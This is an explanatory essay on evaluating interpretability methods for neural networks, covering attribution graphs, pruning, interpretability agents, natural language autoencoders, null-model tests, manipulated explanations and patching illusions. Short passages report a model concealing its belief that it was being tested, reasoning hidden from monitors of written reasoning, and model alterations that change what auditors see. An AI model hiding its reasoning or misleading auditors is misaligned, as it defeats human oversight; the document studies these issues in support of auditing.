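Letting features write to many layers also makes graphs shorter, sometimes by hiding steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained one per layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction that appeared in the longer one, where the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then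 kept reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works that way too, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

### A replacement that agrees half the time

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives the full replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and the two models would presumably agree more often on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens. But the replacement model still uses the original's attention layers, so the matches aren't due to the transcoder alone.

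Small errors matter because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement had a 96% chance of leaving the final answer unchanged, and a single failure was enough to change it, the answer would stay the same with probability $0.96^{17}\approx 0.50$. Real errors aren't independent in this way, but the calculation shows how replacements that are each fairly accurate can together produce a much less accurate copy of the model.

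### Why an exact match proves little

For a single prompt, the researchers can do much better by correcting the errors. They run the original model, record what each MLP really produced, $y^{\ell}$, and add the missing part back as a constant:

$$e^{\ell}=y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell},\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}+e^{\ell}=y^{\ell}$$

They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run and the divisors that kept the model's numbers to a manageable size in that run. The result is a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt is identical to the original model's.

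The replacement model's output is guaranteed to match the original's, whatever the features are. A transcoder full of random numbers would match equally well, because the correction terms would be larger. Even a well-trained transcoder can reach the right output through a different computation. For example, the original model might multiply two signals, $a$ and $b$, while the replacement adds them and needs a correction of 1 to match.

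| | Original: $a \times b$ | Replacement: $a + b + 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt as given, with $a=3$ and $b=2$ | 6 | 6 |
| The same prompt with $a$ switched off | 0 | 3 |

In the original model, $b$ has no effect without $a$. A graph of the replacement model would show two independent contributions, and the output on this prompt would not reveal the mistake. Someone could find it only by changing a signal and comparing the two models.

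The correction terms appear in the graph as error nodes. Arrows lead out of them but none lead in, so we can't trace causes back past them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a program that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what in the request set off the refusal.

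More of the influence is lost to error nodes as a path gets longer. If 80% of the input to the answer comes from features, and 60% of the input to those features comes from the words of the prompt, only $0.8\times0.6=48\%$ of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through them. For a prompt whose next word was "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues found that 80% of the inputs to nodes came from sources other than errors (counting important nodes more heavily), but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. The larger traceable share is the best argument for the cross-layer design, even though that design can hide steps.

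Another way to avoid reconstruction errors is to build graphs from the model's own neurons, which Cammarata considers readable enough to study directly. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, neurons did worse than either kind of transcoder, although the comparison switched off weakly active neurons, which reintroduces some error. A neuron graph might also be large, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

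### What an arrow measures

With attention and the divisors held fixed, a signal travels from one feature to the next only through addition and multiplication by constants. An arrow's strength is therefore the source's activation times a fixed weight, which sums every route to the target that doesn't pass through another feature. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

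In an invented example, a feature that promotes words starting with D has a threshold of 2.5 and receives three arrows. A "Digital" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0, an acronym feature contributes 1.5, and a third feature contributes −0.5. The total is 3.0, so the feature is active at that strength. Without "Digital", the total would be 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation would fall by 3.0 to zero, even though the arrow from "Digital" had a strength of only 2.0. Arrows show how much each source contributes to a feature's input on this prompt, but they can be a poor guide to what would happen on a slightly different one.

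A graph also contains only active features, but sometimes the explanation lies in a feature that stayed inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know what suppressed those "can't answer" features, but the default graph leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method requires someone to already suspect what to compare, while much of a graph's appeal is that people can explore it without a hypothesis.

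Part of the weight between two features is the same on every prompt, so researchers can look for general patterns of influence by listing a feature's strongest connections without choosing a prompt. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute these connections to interference, meaning that because millions of features share the residual stream, large weights arise between features that are never active together and so never affect each other. Giving priority to pairs that are active together made the list more sensible, but this method misses cases where one feature always keeps another off. They had more success with addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that respond to sums.

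### Where the model looked

The most serious omission is how attention heads select which earlier positions to read from. The graph traces the information they copy from those positions but treats the selection as fixed. In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which positions the heads read from, an effect their method can't show.

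This omission matters little for an acronym, but in other cases it can remove the whole explanation. A model can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding the previous "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph for Haiku has arrows from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in much smaller models with older methods, so on this prompt the newer tool reveals less than the older ones.

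Such gaps matter when researchers don't already know how the model reaches its answer, as a multiple-choice question shows. Asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers later had to search by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They describe many such cases, in which the graph is essentially useless.

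### From millions of arrows to a few boxes

The program that prunes the graph ignores the arrows' signs and rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of strengths, then

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other node over paths of all lengths, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then prunes the arrows in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This is the step that cuts the nodes about tenfold for a 20% loss of explained behaviour, and it typically leaves only about one arrow in 500.

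Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs manageable. Their figures for another invented acronym, the International Advanced Security Group, show the effect of that choice. Completeness is the importance-weighted measure that gave 80% in the "telephone" example, except that discarded nodes now count as errors.

| Share of influence the program tries to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
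|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph with 27 nodes would make the best slide, and it explains the least.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then name the nodes and group them into boxes by hand. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers put them in one box because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt. Their finished diagram has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the right letter in the right place, such as "say D_", and then to "say DAG". Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start contribute less.

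The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some boxes include features that don't closely match their labels. One labelled for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him. The features that belong in a box may also differ from prompt to prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, so a box labelled "say during" would be a human summary of several narrower features.

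Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For two-digit addition, the researchers could plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 possible problems, a complete check that few topics in ordinary language allow. The plots exposed several mistakes in their labels. Based on snippets of text, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. The two kinds of feature belong to different steps of the calculation, so the mistake would have changed the diagram's account of how the model adds.

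The losses up to this point have been measured at least roughly, but the loss at the last step has not. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their finished diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Leaving these out is a fair editorial decision, but a reader can't tell from the diagram whether it covers most of the computation or a small part.

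### Testing the arrows on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In the main experiments, they set every feature in a box to the negative of its normal value and observed the effect on the other boxes and the output. The "DAG" results mostly fitted the diagram. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. Suppressing "say _A" had little effect on the answer until the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. They think this is partly because the "say _A" box contains only one feature, while the "say D_" box contains six.

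In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, one pathway works out the last digit and others estimate the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The rough size stayed about right while the last digit changed, as expected if separate pathways compute them. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8, but the same rule fails when the 9 is suppressed, where it predicts 92 and the model answered 91.

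Two broader tests measured the agreement. In the first, the researchers removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In the second, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes could become very inaccurate. These results give reasonable support to claims that one feature activates another in a nearby later layer, but claims about a long chain of steps need to be tested separately.

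Several features of these experiments make agreement easier to get than it looks:

- Direct arrows are almost certain to pass. With attention fixed, changing a feature affects the next one through the same constants that the researchers used to calculate the arrow. If a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the chance of a word, then suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically. Only the effects on C and the word are a real test.
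- The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.
- They often had to push features to negative values, because switching them off wasn't enough to change the output. They suspect that their features capture each mechanism only in part.
- Attention stayed fixed in the tests too, so the experiments can't detect errors that come from ignoring it.

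The case studies also come from prompts on which the method worked. For Haiku, that was only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. This figure measures how often the method helped the researchers understand the model. It doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the graphs captured, even on the successful prompts.

### Which arrows survive new pruning settings?

If the thresholds are arbitrary, one check is to vary them and see which arrows remain. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) did this on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The method computes one full graph, prunes it with several settings (three in one representative run), and scores each arrow by the share of pruned graphs that contain it. Arrows that appear in every pruned graph form a "consensus" circuit.

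| Graph | Arrows | Share of influence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for arrows | 625 | 0.78 |
| Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 (Anthropic's defaults) | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Arrows in at least one graph | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Arrows in all three (the consensus) | 625 | 0.78 |

The first three rows show how much a diagram depends on its settings. Moving from Anthropic's defaults to the lowest thresholds removes 91% of the arrows but lowers the share of influence only from 0.88 to 0.78.

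The consensus adds less than its name suggests, because it is the same as the smallest of the three graphs. It has exactly as many arrows as that graph, and the union has exactly as many as the largest, so each graph must be contained in the next larger one. The arrows in all three are the ones that survive the harshest pruning. Parekh reports that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, but choosing the lowest thresholds at the start would produce the same circuit. Pruning also explains the finding that stable arrows have about 70 times the average influence of those in only one graph, since the program prunes by influence.

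*CIRCUS* offers some independent evidence that the consensus circuit runs through important parts of the model. Parekh erased the activity at a random half of the places in the model, then restored some of it from a normal run. Restoring places on the circuit recovered more of the correct answer than restoring comparable places elsewhere, with a p-value of 0.0004. The experiment didn't test the individual arrows or anyone's interpretation of them.

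The experiments also kept the transcoder fixed, and the transcoder may be the larger source of instability. If transcoders vary with the random seed as much as the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose compared, a second training run could produce different nodes for the same prompt, and adjusting thresholds would not reveal this. A researcher could train two transcoders and check whether their graphs lead to the same predictions about interventions. The graphs could pass this test even if their features didn't match.

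### When AI agents explain the circuit

Reading a graph takes a long time, so researchers increasingly give parts of the work to language models. In 2025, Anthropic's team used automatic labels as a starting point but generally found human ones more reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 run its own experiments. The agent studied circuits made of attention heads and MLPs instead of transcoder features, but it had a similar task of explaining what each part does and which parts work together.

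For each component, the agent looked at experimental results, proposed three to five hypotheses, and chose the next experiments. It could check which tokens an attention head attended to, translate intermediate activity into likely next words, or swap in activity from a different prompt. It made about 14 tool calls per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those that human experts had published for six circuits. By this standard the agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely.

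Haklay and colleagues argue that the standard is weak. One reason is that the experts can be wrong, and an agent that notices their mistake loses marks. For example, a published analysis of Pythia-160M, a small open model, describes one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

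An agent can also score well without learning anything from its experiments. Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, in which Claude explained a fixed set of results in one pass, did about as well as the agent. Some scores are also easier to get than they look. In one task, the experts had sorted 12 components into two groups. Any other division into two groups will agree with theirs on at least 6 of the 12, because the measure pairs up the groups in whichever way gives the better match.

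As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same supposed function can replace each other inside the model. This test checks an explanation against the model's behaviour without needing an expert's answer. They present it as a first step that doesn't solve every problem they found.

The researcher who drew the "DAG" diagram had read the dashboards and chosen the boxes, and had some idea of which labels were doubtful. When an agent makes the diagram, the person who receives it sees labels that look just as certain, but hasn't done that work. If another model has graded the labels, the two models may agree because both were trained on text about well-known circuits.

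### From graphs to sentences

A newer approach produces text instead of a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. They reward the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's post for a wider audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a response to the complexity of what autoencoders and attribution graphs produce.

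The results are much easier to read, but they raise the same problem as the replacement model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or even understandable. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that carries the right information between them but misleads a human reader. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't mention it, and they confirmed their case studies with other techniques. That confirmation is especially important because fluent text is persuasive. The clinicians in *Fool Me Once?* followed wrong advice more often when the explanation was in words.

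Two leading interpretability teams have moved their main effort away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, partly because safety work already needs interpretability. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more of what it does. Investigators also need to know what a model was responding to when it misbehaved.

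Anthropic's team now focuses on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may come to reveal less. Natural language autoencoders are one candidate, since they have already exposed beliefs that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express.

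## How can a picture be tested before it is believed?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found patches of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, presented the result as a warning about statistics.

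Researchers can test a picture of a neural network by running the method that produced it on a system that lacks whatever the method is supposed to find. They can also check whether the picture stays the same when nothing relevant changes, whether the model's behavior changes when they alter the highlighted part, and whether the picture helps people predict what the model will do.

### What went wrong with the salmon

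An fMRI analysis usually runs a separate test on each small block of the brain, called a voxel. At the 0.05 level, a test on pure noise gives a positive result 5% of the time. With 100 independent tests, the average number of false hits and the chance of getting at least one are

$$100\times0.05=5,\qquad 1-0.95^{100}\approx0.994$$

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so Bennett and colleagues say a false positive is almost certain. Early studies often used a stricter significance threshold of 0.001, but according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 100,000 tests at that threshold would still produce up to 100 false positives.

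The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 tests, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005 and the average number of false hits from 5 to 0.05. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that no active regions remained when Bennett's team reanalysed the salmon data with a check of this general kind. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies of living people from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

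This error of inference is separate from any persuasive power of the image, since a plain list of active voxels would have been just as wrong.

The salmon study's own figure may also have misled readers. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on how to present brain images, points out that the study's only figure shows the uncorrected result, while the corrected result, "no clusters", appears only in the text. People often cite the study as proof that fMRI is generally unreliable, although its point was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. The figure is a plausible cause of this confusion, but the miscitations alone can't prove it.

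### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar false result with BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They don't expect the correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

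Their second result came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a label, such as "positive review", from a model's activations. The probe did better than guessing on the random BERT, and no correction will remove that result because the effect is real. The random network passes on information about the words in a review, and those words often reveal the sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment itself.

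The remedy is to compare the trained network with null models instead of with guessing. A researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomized copies, and gives each a score $T$, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least } T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

In an example with made-up numbers, a probe on a trained network classifies 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, with 68% accuracy. The researcher then trains the same probe on 19 random networks.

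| | Accuracy | What the 68% looks like in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points | More than 11 standard errors better |
| 19 random networks | From 62% to 70%, with an average of 66% | Four of the 19 do at least as well |

The score easily beats chance, but its p-value against random networks is $(1+4)/(19+1)=0.25$, so it gives no good evidence that training made the sentiment easier to read. A score of 71% would have beaten all 19 random networks and given a p-value of 0.05.

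The test rejected some results from real probes but not others. With 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and only the later layers were randomized. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers increased it slightly, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layer.

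A result that fails the test may still be correct. BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the embeddings. The test rules out only the further claim that the score reflects something the network learned to compute.

The choice of null model also determines what the test measures. A network with entirely random weights shows what the architecture and the text can produce without training. Comparing the trained network with a copy that keeps only its trained embeddings shows what the later layers add, and comparing it with a partly trained copy shows what the rest of the training added.

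Méloux and colleagues say the test requires only modest computation. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some null models take a single run of the network or less. But these figures are for a single question. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. The Bonferroni level is then $0.05/12\approx0.004$, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Testing sparse autoencoders takes even more computation, because each random network needs a newly trained autoencoder.

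### Several explanations can fit one network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail. Null models mainly help with one of them, a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result comes from chance or from an arbitrary choice | The salmon's active voxels, or a feature that appears with only one random seed | Statistical corrections and repeated runs |
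| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | An attribution graph made mostly of error nodes | Reporting how much the explanation fails to account for |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that each reproduce the same answers | Testing more situations, or allowing fewer kinds of explanation |
| Mismatch: the measurement doesn't match the claim | "Sentiment can be read from the activations" becomes "the network computes sentiment" | Null models and narrower claims |

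They consider non-identifiability the deepest problem and illustrate it with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ both pass.

| | Output for $X=1$, with the rest switched off | Output for $X=0$, with $A$ forced to 1 | Output for $X=0$, with $B$ forced to 1 |
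|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with only $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Forcing one node at a time identifies the correct circuit. More data of the first kind would not, and preferring simpler explanations would eliminate the correct circuit and leave a tie between the two wrong ones. A large network, though, may have many overlapping pathways, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Until someone finds those interventions, researchers can say only that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour, and they don't have the evidence to justify a diagram that shows just one.

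### Does the picture stay the same when it should?

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that changes to a photograph that a person can hardly see can give its heatmap almost any appearance, while the network's output stays roughly constant. In one example, the heatmap spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

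They trace the problem to the geometry of networks. A function with one input shows how an output can hold steady while its gradient swings:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x)$$

At $x=0$ the gradient is 11. At $x\approx0.003$ it is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.003. Both gradients are correct, so a gradient map would be faithful at each point. But over any wider range the function rises with a slope of about 1, which neither gradient shows. An unstable map may therefore be accurate about tiny changes and still mislead someone who wants to know which part of the photograph matters.

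Other attacks change the model instead of the photograph. Several target feature visualizations, which are images generated to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit that responds differently to such images than to natural photographs. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Changing the visualizations of the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

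Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few people will receive a model sabotaged in this way, so they also examined ordinary networks. If a visualization for a "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in cats, the network should process it through much the same units as photographs of cats. They found that networks process visualizations through largely different units. This check requires neither sabotage nor random weights, and it counts against the visualizations that people use in practice.

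Circuits have proved vulnerable too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) studied circuits that a program finds by scoring each small filter in an image classifier on its influence over a chosen unit and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Their first attack changed both the artificial images and the photographs that most activate a layer's units, but the circuits stayed fairly stable. So they designed a second attack, which retrains the model to lower the rank of the original top filters while preserving the chosen unit's visualization. In the published version, Nanfack and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6. The first attack reduced the models' accuracy by less than 1%.

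This result is harder to interpret than the one from the altered photographs. Retraining changes the weights, so the model may have started to compute the same thing with different filters, in which case the circuit should have changed. The attack shows that a company could influence what an auditor sees without noticeably changing the model's performance, but not that circuits from untouched models are wrong.

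An ordinary stability check is easy to run. A researcher adds slight noise to the input or changes the random seed, then runs the method again. Searching for the slight change that alters the picture most takes more work. Either check can rule out a picture that depends on details nobody meant to explain, but stability alone is weak evidence that a picture describes the network. An edge detector, for example, gives almost the same outline every time, even though its output contains no information about the network.

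### Does the model respond as the picture implies?

If a heatmap marks the junco's head as important, covering the head should change the class score more than covering the branch. Researchers can test a model's internal parts in a similar way, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they suppressed features in their attribution graphs. A common technique is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activity from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

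Researchers often want to find a single direction in the activity, not a whole component, so they copy only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\text{patched}_B=\text{act}_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the two activations extend along $v$. This version can make the model respond as expected even when the component normally plays no part in the answer.

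A hypothetical component with two numbers shows how. The first number differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts do use the second number, and the model would output "Paris" if that number were 1, but it is 0 on both prompts.

| | First number (ignored later) | Second number (read later) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt | −1 | 0 |
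| Colosseum prompt after copying the whole component | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt after copying only along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal direction is $v=(0.71,\,0.71)$. The activations have projections of 0.71 and −0.71 onto it, so the patch adds $1.41\times(0.71,\,0.71)=(1,\,1)$. The difference between the prompts comes from the ignored number, but the patch also changes the dormant number. The component contributed nothing on either prompt before the patch. Because the patched model outputs "Paris", however, a researcher could easily conclude that this direction stores the landmark's location.

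The same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find directions that carry the position of the repeated name, then copied the values along those directions from a prompt with the first two names swapped. A successful patch should make the model answer "John". The results below come from the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

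| What the researchers copied | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

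(A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.) Patching the MLP direction has a sizeable effect, although patching the whole MLP has almost none. If the direction were genuine, removing the part of it that later weights ignore should make no difference, but doing so removes most of the effect. The residual-stream direction loses only a little of its effect in the same check, so patching can also find genuine directions.

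Another reading is that the MLP does contain the information, in two parts that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair. They also found that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small set of examples. The illusion may explain why editing a fact in a language model can work even in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact.

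Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the network with two copying nodes, switching off $A$ changes nothing, because $B$ takes over. A part that seems to have no effect may still be one of several that can each perform the same function.

If intervening on the part of the model that a picture highlights makes no difference to the output, and no other part can do the same job, that is strong evidence against the picture. If the output does change, that is weaker evidence for the picture, especially if the researcher searched for a direction that would produce the effect. An intervention takes little computation, often just a few extra runs, but it requires access to the model's internals. Further checks, such as comparing a direction with its whole component, take more researcher time than computer time.

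### Can people predict what the model will do?

If a picture helps someone understand a model, that person should get better at predicting the model's behaviour. We can test this without knowing the correct explanation, by checking the person's predictions against the model's output.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tried this with 64 people from technical backgrounds in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw the network's results for 12 similar photographs, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. The group with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, against 55.1% for the group without. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra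 photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same in both groups.

Even 60.7% is a poor result. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants were worst at predicting the network's errors, foreseeing 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses across all groups. The maps did affect which features participants noticed, but noticing them evidently didn't help much in predicting when the network would fail. Things a map can highlight, such as a horse's legs, made up 83.9% of the features participants mentioned when they had maps, compared with 54.6% without maps.

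In a larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and divided them among three tasks. Some learned from examples with real saliency maps, some from examples without maps, and some from examples with uninformative maps, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the model. Most such experiments lack this last control. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for new photographs, shown without maps. In the table, 1 means the same accuracy as people who never saw a map.

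| Task | Uninformative maps | Best real maps |
|---|---|---|
| Telling huskies from wolves, with a model that relies on the background | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Telling two families of leaves apart | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Telling two species of fox apart, with a model that often confuses them | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Uninformative maps lowered accuracy in two of the three tasks, and Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is thin, because the drops were small and the differences between groups in the fox task were not significant overall. But the uninformative maps do rule out the possibility that the good results came simply from people paying more attention when shown any map. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about a third on the huskies and wolves, while the uninformative maps didn't help.

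No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues explain this much as Müller does, by saying that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. They also found that a method's score on a standard faithfulness measure did not predict how much it helped people. So a map can be faithful to the model and still fail this test because people can't use it.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) found that people tend to assume a classifier will give the answer they would give themselves. The 631 participants saw a photograph and two labels, and predicted which label the network had chosen. Saliency maps improved their accuracy when the network was wrong and reduced it by a smaller amount when the network was right.

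The clearest figures compare participants who saw nothing but the photograph and labels with those who also saw maps and well-chosen example photographs.

| | Correct predictions when the network was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Maps and examples | 78.9% | 44.0% |

Part of this improvement is general scepticism. With explanations, participants expected the network to be right less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But they also got somewhat better at telling the two cases apart. Without explanations, they expected a right answer 85% of the time when the network was right and 67% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. With explanations, the gap was 23 points.

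Whether that is useful depends on how often the network fails. The experiment included twice as many wrong answers as right ones, which favours anything that makes people suspicious. Explanations made people's predictions 6.4 points less accurate when the network was right and 11.4 points more accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, they would improve predictions overall only if the network were wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still help someone whose job is to catch errors, even with a network that is wrong much less often.

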